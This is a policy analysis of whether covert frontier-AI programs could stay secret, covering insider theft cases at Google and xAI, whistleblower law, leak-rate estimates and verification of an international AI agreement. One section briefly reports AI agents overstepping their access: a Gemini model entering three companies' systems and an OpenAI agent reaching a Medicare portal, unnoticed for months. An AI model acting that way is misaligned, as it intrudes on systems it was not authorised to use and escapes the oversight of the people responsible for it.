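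A program that wanted to prevent defections would also need to refuse some private foreign trips. Americans with security clearances generally have to report such trips in advance, but most can still go. The program might need to ask families to move to a guarded site, but Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, told AI Frontiers that top engineers would rather join a startup than live in rural North Dakota.

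Sella Nevo, who led a RAND study of security for AI models, thinks that fear is exaggerated. In the same article, he points out that most staff don't need direct access to a model's weights, so only small groups would have to accept the strictest conditions. Restricting access this way is a good way to protect a program's contents but doesn't help hide its existence, because researchers without access to the weights still know what the program is doing.

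Nobody seems to have asked AI researchers in a published survey whether they would accept these terms. Scher and colleagues estimated that leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. Chinese developers account for a fifth of the names they counted, which leaves about 4,000 elsewhere. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 percent of these are US citizens and 80 percent of the citizens pass the checks. A team of 470 would then need about one in four of the remaining 1,920 people to accept.

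A single company would find it much harder to go secret. If the GPT-5 team did so under the same assumptions and half of those eligible agreed, only 113 of its 470 members would remain. The other 357 would know something had changed, and many would soon work for competitors.

China would have fewer changes to make. Most of DeepSeek's traceable authors have never worked or studied abroad, and officials reportedly already control the travel of the most important staff. Restricting publication would be the most visible change, because Chinese companies have built their reputations on open models and detailed papers.

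### How far the description holds

The description "small, well paid and internationally mobile" fits American research teams better than it fits the companies around them. A few hundred people may build a model, but Anthropic now employs 5,300. Pay is very high, although most of Anthropic's staff have probably earned less than half of their first stock grants. Researchers move between employers, and many came from abroad, but moves to a rival state are less common. Only 10 of the 100 Chinese-born researchers in the best available sample went to China in six years.

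Chinese teams are also small, and their stock is becoming more valuable, but too little has been published to establish what a typical researcher earns. Researchers can move from DeepSeek to ByteDance or Tencent, but an unknown number of the most important ones now reportedly need official permission to leave China.

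## What AI company staff have disclosed, taken or protested so far

Since 2023, AI company employees have copied confidential files, talked to journalists, resigned in protest, signed open letters and complained to regulators. Outsiders know the most about the thefts, because prosecutors and employers had to explain in court what happened and when.

### Linwei Ding and Google's data centers

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to write software for the data centers where it trains AI models. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began copying confidential files in May 2022 and uploaded more than 1,000 of them to a personal account over the next year. He pasted material from Google's documents into the notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded those. Google's software for monitoring file transfers did not catch this.

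The files described Google's AI chips, the equipment that connects them, and the software that makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer. The charges did not involve any model's weights. A rival with the files would still need chips and researchers, but it could skip some of Google's trial and error.

Google called Ding a junior employee, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024). Google limited the most sensitive files to staff whose jobs involved them, but Ding's job was to work on the systems those files described. Compartmentalization gives little protection against an employee who steals his own department's secrets.

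Less than a month after the uploads began, the head of Rongshu, a young Beijing company, offered Ding a job as chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and stock. Investors later heard that Ding owned 20 percent of the company, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. He spent five months in China from October 2022, helping Rongshu raise money while still working for Google.

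By May 2023 he had also founded his own company, Zhisuan, to develop software for running large groups of AI chips. A document he sent to its members said they had experience with Google's platform and needed only to "replicate and upgrade it", then adapt it to China. Even with high pay, Google could not easily match a one-fifth stake in one company and the top job at another.

Google's monitoring did catch Ding once, when he uploaded more files to a second personal account while in China on December 2, 2023. He told a Google investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and on December 8 he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. The investigator did not know about the earlier files or the Chinese companies. On December 14 Ding booked a one-way flight to Beijing for January 7, and on December 26 he resigned.

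Three days later, Google learned that Ding had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. It searched his network history and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Security footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at his California office on days when Ding was in China. The FBI searched his home on January 6, the day before his flight.

Google took 19 months to discover the main theft, and discovered it because Ding had promoted his company at a conference. An employee who resigned quietly and waited a year before approaching investors might never have faced an investigation.

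### What the prosecutors proved

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, a charge that requires intent to benefit a foreign government. The FBI called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

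In August, less than seven months after Ding was convicted of economic espionage, Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted him of those charges, ruling that the evidence did not show an intention to help the Chinese government. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge as finding no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China had government ties. Chhabria had earlier found overwhelming evidence that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

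The timing weakened the espionage case. Prosecutors pointed to presentations in which Ding cited Chinese AI policy, and to his application to a Shanghai program that rewards people for bringing expertise to China. Those date from November and December 2023, but the judge had to decide what Ding intended when he copied the files, between May 2022 and April 2023.

It is also unclear whether anyone in China used the files or whether a rival gained from the theft. Ding's lawyers told the jury that prosecutors had no evidence he intended to use the documents to benefit his startup or the Chinese government, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The theft convictions did not require proof of use, because the law covers copying with the intention to benefit someone other than the owner.

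Ding received a prison sentence of one year less a day, followed by two years of supervised release, and must repay about $189,000. His lawyers said that Zhisuan no longer exists and that he may have to leave the United States (Mint, *500 secret AI files and a China startup*). He is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the United States also imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

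This punishment is mild compared with the roughly nine years that Fuchs and Greenglass each served for atomic espionage. An engineer considering a similar theft today would also risk losing their career, but that might matter little to someone who planned to build a new one in China.

### Xuechen Li and xAI

Li was one of xAI's first 20 or so engineers. He helped develop its Grok model and had access to components across all of its technology, according to xAI's *Complaint* (2025) in its lawsuit against him. Li could apparently see most of what xAI did, whereas Ding had access to one large part of Google's work. This fits the intuition that each member of a small team knows more and can therefore do more damage.

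In July 2025 Li received about $7 million for xAI shares he had sold, with the last payment on July 25. xAI alleges that he copied confidential files to personal storage the same day. He resigned three days later, having already accepted a job at OpenAI. His situation fits the earlier model, in which an insider with savings and another job offer has less to lose, but the complaint does not establish a motive.

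xAI says that Li deleted logs and renamed and compressed files to hide the copying. It noticed on August 11, during a routine review of its security software's logs, 17 days after the copying and eight days before he was due to start at OpenAI. Google had taken 19 months to detect the theft of its files, but xAI had far fewer employees to watch, and the methods used in the two cases were different.

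xAI says Li admitted taking the files, both in a handwritten statement and in meetings with his lawyer present. It also says he changed the password of the main storage account on the day he received the company's first letter, and later claimed he could not remember the new one. These are one side's allegations, but a handwritten admission would be strong evidence if it is as the company describes.

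A federal court acted on the allegations within days. Its *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) required Li to hand over his devices and passwords, and barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI had confirmed that its files had been deleted. Li's lawyer conceded that the court would issue some order but worried that parts of it could force Li to incriminate himself, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). The temporary order did not decide whether Li had broken the law.

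No one has proved that the files were meant for OpenAI, either. xAI sued OpenAI separately, arguing that OpenAI had recruited Li to learn about Grok. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that case in February 2026 and again, for good, in June. OpenAI says Li never worked there and it never obtained any of xAI's secrets, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Suffers Second Court Blow In A Month*. The complaint against Li mentions foreign entities only as possible users of the material.

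In the OpenAI case, xAI had complained that Li gave a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him. Lin ruled that asking new hires about their past work does not amount to encouraging theft, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports. Otherwise, employers would risk a lawsuit whenever they asked a candidate about an earlier job.

An engineer can therefore change companies, remember what worked and use much of it without being named in a court case. Perhaps a tenth to a fifth of staff leave each year, so job moves probably spread far more technical knowledge than theft does. Most of these moves are between American companies, so they matter less to a rival state unless it also hires people who leave.

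Theft may also be more common than two famous cases suggest. Law360's *Judge Skeptical Of XAI's Claims In OpenAI Trade Secrets Suit* reports that the judge noted several former xAI employees had allegedly downloaded source code or other confidential material before leaving. These are also allegations, and people sometimes keep work files out of carelessness.

### How long companies kept incidents secret

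AI companies advertise that they are building models but have reason to hide embarrassing incidents, so those incidents are a better test of whether their staff can keep quiet.

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from employees' discussions. The New York Times, citing two people familiar with the incident, reported in July 2024 that executives had told staff at a company meeting in April 2023 but decided not to tell the public. A few hundred employees probably knew, but the story stayed out of the press for about 15 months.

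Google kept a more serious incident quiet for a shorter time. In May 2026 one of its Gemini models entered the systems of three companies. Google confirmed this in September, only after the Wall Street Journal reported it. This does not show that a Google employee leaked the information, since the three companies, their security contractors or government officials may also have known.

OpenAI itself disclosed the third incident, at least to the Australian government. One of its agents got access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, in June 2026. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on September 10.

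| Incident | Time from staff knowledge to disclosure | Who brought it out |
|---|---|---|
| Hacker in OpenAI's messaging system, 2023 | About 15 months | Two people familiar with it, through the New York Times |
| Gemini model in three companies, 2026 | At most about four months | The Wall Street Journal; its source could be inside or outside Google |
| OpenAI agent in Medicare portal, 2026 | About 10 to 40 days | OpenAI, to the Australian government |

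In the Medicare case, about two months or more passed before OpenAI knew what its agent had done, and until then no employee could have leaked it. If AI agents do more of the work in future, few people may be able to report a violation at first because nobody has read the logs.

None of these incidents stayed secret for as long as Biopreparat did. But the table, like Grimes's sample, omits secrets that were never revealed, so it probably makes companies look leakier than they are.

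The incidents also provide little evidence about the loss of technical secrets, because a newspaper can report that a model broke into three companies without printing anything that would help a rival build a similar model.

### Staff letters and the price of leaving

In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned as chief executive within days. The episode shows how quickly almost an entire staff can act together over a shared grievance, although this one did not concern secret wrongdoing.

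Vox reported in May 2024 that departing OpenAI staff had to sign an agreement never to criticize the company, or risk losing equity they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Altman apologized, said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and promised to change the paperwork. The company then released most former employees from the terms.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him about 85 percent of his family's wealth. His case shows that a very large penalty does not silence everyone, but not how many others signed because of the money. The terms probably did keep some people quiet, since the public learned of the terms only once one or more former employees were willing to talk.

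NDTV reported in September 2026 that Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic before his equity vested, so he gave up money he would have earned by staying. Most of his colleagues with similar worries may have stayed, but there is no count of them.

Employees give up less by signing a letter than by resigning. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks from AI. Six of them withheld their names. "Pacing the Frontier", a letter published in July 2026, had more than 1,100 signatures at launch. If all the signatories were technical staff at leading AI companies, they would make up over a fifth of the estimated 5,000 such staff, but other people may also have signed. The increase still suggests that open disagreement has become much less risky than two years earlier.

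Staff can sign a public letter opposing the industry's direction without disclosing their employer's secrets. In an open company, resignations and letters may even reduce leaks, because they give unhappy staff another way to protest.

A covert program could not allow its staff to publish protest letters, because a letter would expose a project that officially did not exist. We cannot tell from the record of AI companies how many unhappy insiders in such a program would break the law, because the companies' staff have never had to choose between keeping quiet and breaking it.

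### What the law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, gives AI staff the most specific protection of any law in force in the United States. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. These companies may not punish certain employees for reporting that the company has violated the act, or that its activities create a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

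Employees can report to the state attorney general, to a federal authority or to someone inside the company with the power to act. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on what they have done about the report. An employee who sues successfully over retaliation can recover legal fees.

The protection for specific dangers covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer who trains models without that duty would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. Much of what worries AI staff is legal, even when they consider it reckless, so the general law may not protect an engineer who reports it.

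SB 53 would do little to expose secret government programs, which it was not written to detect. It does not protect an employee who tells a newspaper or a foreign government. If the federal government ran the program, the employee could report it to the same authorities that had approved it. Countries that wanted whistleblowers to help check compliance with an agreement would need to protect reports to an international body, and each would have to accept that its own citizens might make such reports.

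Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025 with support from both parties. As introduced, it would cover contractors as well as employees and protect reports of security weaknesses in AI systems even if no law had been broken. It would also stop employers from making staff sign these rights away, the problem that OpenAI's exit terms raised.

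Few formal complaints are known. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission about OpenAI's confidentiality agreements. They alleged that the agreements made staff waive their right to whistleblower rewards and get the company's consent before disclosing information to regulators. OpenAI responded that its policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures. The complaint did not reveal a secret AI project.

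Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety at OpenAI, wrote a memo to the board saying the company was not doing enough to stop foreign governments, particularly China's, from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024. He considers the memo part of the reason, while OpenAI says it dismissed him for leaking information and that his security concerns played no part. Outsiders cannot settle which account is right, but other employees with similar concerns may have taken the dismissal as a warning.

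Confidential reports could be more common than these cases suggest. California's attorney general must publish anonymized figures on SB 53 reports from 2027, which will be the first count of how often staff use the law. A low number could mean that companies behave well, that few employees qualify, or that employees are afraid to report.

### A tentative leak rate

The two theft cases allow a rough calculation. Suppose the leading AI companies had an average of 4,000 technical staff from the start of 2023 to the fall of 2026. That makes about 15,000 staff-years. Counting both Ding and Li, the rate of known theft is

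2 / 15,000 ≈ 1.3 in 10,000 per person per year.

With only two cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 5 in 10,000 because of chance alone. The best estimate is a quarter or less of the rate for spies at Los Alamos. At that estimate, a team of 500 would have about a 23 percent chance of at least one theft in four years, though the uncertainty in the rate means the chance could be anywhere from 3 to 62 percent.

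The calculation has other weaknesses. Ding worked on data-center software, and the 4,000 may leave out thousands of company employees in such jobs. Including them would lower the rate. There is no verdict against Li in xAI's case, and excluding him would halve the rate. But if companies detect and publicize only one theft in five, the true rate is almost 7 in 10,000, which is within the Los Alamos range. Companies have good reasons to settle such cases quietly, because suing would show customers and investors that their security failed.

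Careful spies would be even harder to count. Ding and Li both uploaded files from company laptops, and Ding told an audience of investors about his new company. An employee who memorized documents and met a foreign officer once a month would leave no such trail. The four Los Alamos spies became known over 69 years, so three years of court records from AI companies are almost certainly incomplete.

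A similar estimate for exposure is even weaker. If 500 people at OpenAI knew about the 2023 hack for 15 months before it reached the press, that is one exposure in 625 person-years, or 1.6 per 1,000 person-years, which is 400 times Grimes's rate. This estimate has the same selection problem as the table of incidents. OpenAI had also announced the hack at a staff meeting, and no one would handle a secret program that way.

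A classified program would probably have less theft than these companies. Computers for secret work do not normally connect to the open internet, so Ding and Li could not have made their uploads in the same way. Officials would have asked about Ding's five months in China, and prison sentences for betraying state secrets can be far longer than his. Edward Snowden still copied files from the NSA, which had most of these controls.

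## What experts say about staff as a leak risk and as a means of detection

For the RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked experts how a rival might obtain the methods behind an AI model. The experts rated human intelligence (spying through people) as highly feasible for attackers at all five levels of capability. They gave the same rating to other risks that involve no hacking, especially weaknesses in a company's staff and procedures.

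These are judgments about what attackers could do, so they don't give a leak rate per person. But they cover leaks that are mostly missing from the court cases, such as an engineer explaining a method to a friend at a conference.

### Secrets that fit in a conversation

The RAND report deals with algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance. At that rate, a developer whose methods are a year ahead needs about a third of the computing power for the same result (2^(12/8) is about 2.8). For a rival with 100,000 chips, stealing a year's worth of methods could help as much as buying another 180,000.

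A company can keep a model's weights on a few guarded servers and watch for large transfers, but its methods are in code, documents, chat messages and people's memories. Someone can give away an important method in a few sentences. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways a rival could get these methods. Some don't require disloyalty, since an employee can reveal too much in a talk or at a party, and technical controls alone can't prevent that.

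Foreign governments may also be trying harder to steal AI. Lohn (2026) told a US congressional commission in April that China had limited reasons to do so until recently, but that this was changing because the best models now give an advantage in cyberattacks. He said China may want weights, algorithms, chips or the tacit knowledge used in training, meaning skills that are hard to write down. Hackers can copy weights, but tacit knowledge is easier to get from the people who have it.

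The RAND report describes five levels of protection for algorithmic insights. The first two consist mostly of ordinary good practice and add little work. The third adds formal rules for classifying data, separate computer networks and a program to spot insider threats, but a company could probably still run much as before. At the top two levels, researchers would work in isolated, shielded facilities, pass government-standard background checks and accept limits on travel and communication. Companies might need government help with some of these measures.

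Compartmentalization is the main principle, and it gets stricter from the second level up. It hinders researchers because they often solve problems by talking to one another. A team of 200 has 19,900 possible pairs of colleagues. If managers split it into ten groups of 20 that may not discuss their work with each other, only 1,900 pairs remain, a cut of more than 90 percent. Most of the excluded pairs would never have talked anyway, but managers can't know in advance which conversations would have produced an idea.

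Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect this conflict between security and productivity to be sharper for methods than for weights. A company that thought thieves were more interested in its weights might therefore protect those strictly and its methods only lightly. Its staff could then work and talk fairly freely, but a spy among them could learn a great deal.

### Using staff to check an agreement

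An employee who can leak a method in conversation can also report a forbidden training run. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, describe six largely independent ways for states to verify an AI agreement. Three rely on security features in AI chips or on devices attached to the chips. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence.

In a whistleblower program, a company or state would first declare to inspectors what it had used its chips for. Employees could read some of these claims in confidence. Engineers who knew that a group of chips had trained a model in March would notice if their employer had declared those chips idle. This could work even in a compartmentalized project, because the engineers would not need to understand the whole project.

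Baker and colleagues also want employees to meet inspectors regularly in person, which would make it harder for an employer to silence them. If every employee has these meetings, the employer can't use them to tell who has reported something. The program could also accept anonymous reports and pay rewards. Reports would be confidential and limited to violations, so that employees would not hand over unrelated technical secrets.

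Interviews can expose a violation even when nobody wants to report it. Inspectors would ask a limited set of agreed questions and look for contradictions. Accomplices could agree on a false story, but some might tell it badly. If each interview with an insider had a 5 percent chance of exposing the lie, the chance of exposing it would be 23 percent with five interviews and 64 percent with 20 (1 − 0.95^20).

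The percentages are invented, and well-rehearsed insiders might do better under questioning. But in the earlier calculation, the chance that any of 20 insiders would talk within four years was only about 3 percent, even at the higher leak rate. Questioning insiders could therefore make a small group much easier to detect. Inspectors would first have to find the insiders, though, and a covert program would not disclose who they are.

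National intelligence agencies can intercept messages, break into computers or recruit a source without the other state's cooperation. Baker and colleagues prefer them to an international spy service because national agencies already have the skills and states would not want to let an international body spy on them. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national agencies. Smaller countries could also rely on the United States and China to watch each other, since both would have strong reasons to catch a violation.

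Human sources may become more important as AI improves, though this is still a prediction. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article on the CIA's website, argues that AI will make technical spying cheap and flood the world with disinformation. AI may also make electronic communications less secure. These changes would make a trusted person inside a program more valuable.

Baker and colleagues like personnel-based verification because it is simple and states could start it at short notice, whereas hardware checks still need research and may require states to install millions of devices. Staff could also reveal attempts to defeat the hardware checks, because somebody has to tamper with the chips. A violator might evade chip monitoring by spreading its training over a very large number of small computers, but it would probably need many accomplices to do so.

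They nevertheless call the reliability of personnel-based verification unclear. Whistleblowing depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices, and interviews depend on how well those accomplices lie. A cheating state chooses its own accomplices and can prepare them. Even accurate leak rates from ordinary companies may therefore overstate how likely a covert program is to leak.

### Finding a project that nobody has declared

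Scher reviewed 28 ways to verify restrictions on AI research and thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective against covert projects. This ranking does not mean that either would usually succeed. They rank so high partly because AI research leaves less for satellites and inspectors to detect than past weapons work did.

The physical signs disappear quickly as a site gets smaller, according to *How to Catch a GPU*:

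| Size in H100-equivalents | What an observer could see from outside |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | A large cooling plant, unusual for a building of that size |
| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 | A 12-meter container with no distinctive cooling |

Satellites can reliably spot the largest of these sites if nobody is hiding them, though the evidence comes from a single open study. Human sources could help find the smaller ones, but smaller sites employ fewer people and attract less local attention, so human sources are scarcer for the sites that satellites can't reliably spot.

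Scher also suggests looking for indirect signs. Financial records may show someone renting chips or hiring, and friends or former colleagues may know where a researcher has gone. Inspectors could search offices and computers, because research is difficult and people usually write down their ideas and results.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is one precedent in international law. It lets inspectors interview staff at a facility. It also lets member countries request a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member state, which that state can't refuse, but no country has ever requested one. An AI agreement could include similar powers, but governments might still be reluctant to use them against a powerful rival.

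Experts disagree about whether to develop better lie detectors. Scher would fund the research and use lie detectors as an extra check on researchers and officials. He thinks even a weak signal could be a reason to investigate further. The CIA and NSA already require polygraph tests of all their staff, although scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening. Baker and colleagues agree that a better detector would make interviews more reliable, but don't recommend developing one because governments could abuse it.

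### Following a few hundred names

If only a few hundred people can push frontier AI forward, observers could try to keep track of each of them. In a blog post, MIRI, the institute where Scher works, estimates that progress in algorithms would fall to perhaps 33 percent of its current rate if the top 500 researchers stopped doing frontier research, though it describes this figure as an uncertain gut estimate. MIRI also argues that making sure 500 particular people are not working on a forbidden project doesn't look very hard.

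Even if the guess is right, watching these researchers would slow progress without stopping it. At a third of the historical rate, the computing power needed for a given result would halve every two years instead of every eight months, falling to an eighth after six years. A covert project would probably progress more slowly than this, because the calculation assumes that everyone outside the top 500 keeps working.

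Observers would look for researchers who dropped out of public view, but some do so because of illness, family or a job at a secretive company. If 5 percent of a list of 500 researchers dropped out of view for such reasons each year, that would be 25 people. A covert program that recruited another 50 from the list would triple that number, which observers ought to notice.

On a list of 5,000, about 250 people would disappear from view anyway, and the same 50 recruits would raise that number by only a fifth, so a short list is much more useful, provided the program needs the people on it.

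Monitoring where researchers work has little support outside MIRI so far. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, and only two include such monitoring. Scher is the lead author of both. Five of the eight include whistleblower protection, which is less intrusive because it doesn't require watching people who have done nothing wrong.

### What Flerov could tell from a library

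Georgii Flerov, the physicist who warned Stalin in 1942, was serving in the Soviet air force when he looked through foreign physics journals at a university library in Voronezh. Two years earlier he had helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own, and he wanted to see how other physicists had responded. He found no response, and the leading physicists in the field had stopped publishing on fission. He correctly concluded that the Americans were working on it in secret.

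Flerov's inference worked because physicists had published freely on fission until 1940, which made their silence easy to see, and because he knew the field well enough to know who should have been writing. He could have learned little from the absence of American physicists from their universities, since many had left for other war projects, such as radar. Those projects could not so easily explain why papers on fission had stopped.

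Even so, he couldn't tell from the journals where the project was, how big it was or whether it was succeeding. Soviet intelligence had also heard about Western work on a bomb some seven months before he wrote to Stalin, so his letter only supported what spies had already reported. His inference is also a famous success, and nobody has counted the scientists who wrongly took a similar silence as a sign of a secret project.

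Flerov's method works best against a program started in a laboratory that publishes its research. Observers would therefore learn more from it about DeepSeek than about American AI companies, which already publish less.

### How a state could avoid the watchers

A state could start with a small group it already trusts and watch its members closely. This would reduce the number of possible whistleblowers and make it difficult for foreign agents to approach the members. But the most loyal researchers may not be the best ones, and a very small group would struggle to cover research, engineering and data work.

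Another option is to train people who aren't on anyone's list. DeepSeek's largely home-grown staff and the three inexperienced physicists of the Nth Country Experiment suggest that this can work. But the physicists knew that their goal was possible, and new AI researchers could likewise repeat published methods more easily than discover better ones. Their teachers might also be under observation.

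An agreement to halt frontier research could make recruitment easier by putting many researchers out of their usual work. A reader of the MIRI post suggested that a drug cartel might hire some of them for its own project. A member of the MIRI team replied that the necessary skills are rare, and that social pressure and government action would discourage people from joining, as they do with terrorist groups. This reply is weaker for a state, which, unlike a cartel, could appeal to recruits' patriotism and offer them legal protection.

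A list of 500 names could be valuable to observers while those people are still essential, but AI systems could make it nearly useless a few years later. Scher points out that once these systems are good enough at research, a project would need only computing power. MIRI uses the same point to argue for an early agreement.

### Plan A's hidden project

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) until 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, co-wrote it. *AI 2040* recommends this plan, called Plan A, but doesn't predict that it will happen. The group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence altogether but can gain time to prepare for it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

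Under Plan A, the two countries find nearly all existing AI chips, move them to data centers that both can inspect, and jointly control the supply of new ones. The plan assumes that each side will cheat if it can. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post he describes as giving only his own opinions, that the team expects to trace 98.5 percent of chips. He writes that a project using the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better ones.

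The team's own range is somewhat lower, with an estimate that China could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, if it began diverting chips a year before the deal. In one branch of the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and roughly half are for AI research, so the covert project has about a two-hundredth of the computing power that everyone else uses for research.

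This argument depends mainly on chips, but staff still matter because they can leak methods. Historically, better algorithms have halved the computing power needed for a given result every eight months. At that rate, about five years of progress would make up for a 200-fold shortage of chips, and the covert project could do what would have taken 100 million chips with the older methods. One author explained that Plan A deliberately allows computing power to grow while tightly limiting algorithmic progress, because algorithms, unlike chips, spread to covert projects.

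Others would prefer to limit the chips. In a follow-up post, also called *Plan A*, a member of the team discusses a criticism by Tom Davidson, who compares the extra computing power to dry tinder because companies could quickly use it for restricted research if the agreement collapsed. The post accepts that limiting computing power instead of algorithms might be easier to enforce. It would also reduce the need to police what researchers discover and tell one another.

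The same post says that many team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that they remain very uncertain. The estimate of more than a decade is therefore best read as the result of one set of assumptions. It would be too long if the hidden project found a much more efficient method or began with AI systems that could already do most research. The post describes covert projects as much more worrying if the deal begins after AI has reached that point.

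Plan A favors openness about AI research, but one reader wanted to restrict advanced knowledge to researchers with security clearances, and to station Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. An author replied that such limits would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks, though he was open to them if there was enough political support.

Another participant pointed out that under the reader's plan, both governments would learn of any very efficient method and could then use it in secret. Clearances would keep the method from the public but not from the two states most able to hide a large project. Publishing it would give it to everyone, leaving staff no secret to leak. Neither option keeps dangerous methods from a participating government that intends to cheat.

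The scenario expresses very high confidence that no covert project exists by 2040, largely because it predicts better lie detectors and ways to monitor AI without revealing private data. If those tools worked, the number of insiders would matter much less, since inspectors could ask officials and believe the answers. But this confidence depends on imagined future technology, so it does not help a government that has to judge a rival's honesty today.

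### Paying people to report their own country

A foreign reward for reporting a secret program can look like a bribe to commit treason. If the United States offered a Chinese engineer $10 million and a new home for revealing a hidden data center, China would probably treat the engineer as a spy. The United States would probably react the same way to a Chinese offer to an American engineer. A government that wanted such rewards in an agreement would have to accept that its own staff could be offered them too.

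The best answer is for states to consent to this reporting in advance. In the program that Baker and colleagues describe, the states being checked cooperate, and employees privately report only a narrow set of violations. If each country wrote this into its own law, an employee who reported a violation this way would be following the law. Limiting what employees may report also helps to distinguish whistleblowing from selling designs.

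Scher proposes that national leaders say publicly that joining a covert project is a serious offense, even under orders, and encourage people to report such projects. He cites a 1973 precedent, in which CIA director James Schlesinger ordered all employees to report activities outside the agency's legal charter. But those employees reported to the head of their own agency, so they didn't have to trust a foreign government. A leader running a covert program could also make the same public statement without meaning it.

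Arms control treaties offer a more limited precedent. From SALT I in 1972 to New START, they allowed the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, to monitor each other's missiles with satellites and other technical means, and banned interference with this monitoring. But the governments did not agree to let a rival pay their engineers, which would involve their loyalty much more directly.

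An international fund, rather than a rival's intelligence service, could pay the rewards. All the parties could contribute to it and agree beforehand on what counts as a violation. This would make a reward look less like a bribe, but it would also give a cheating state a vote on the rules and perhaps a chance to learn who had applied.

Scher also proposes asylum, which whistleblowers have good reason to want, given how often Beri and Baker (2026) found retaliation. But an AI researcher who moves abroad takes valuable knowledge along, so the host country would have a reason to welcome even people whose reports were weak. Sending whistleblowers to a neutral country, or barring them from frontier AI work for a few years, would reduce this incentive, but it would also make asylum less attractive to people who love their work.

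Consent works best for countries that mostly intend to comply, because their staff can report a violation by one company or ministry without opposing the state. A government that runs a covert program has already broken its word, so its staff could not count on the legal protection it had promised. Their only protection may be a foreign reward or asylum.
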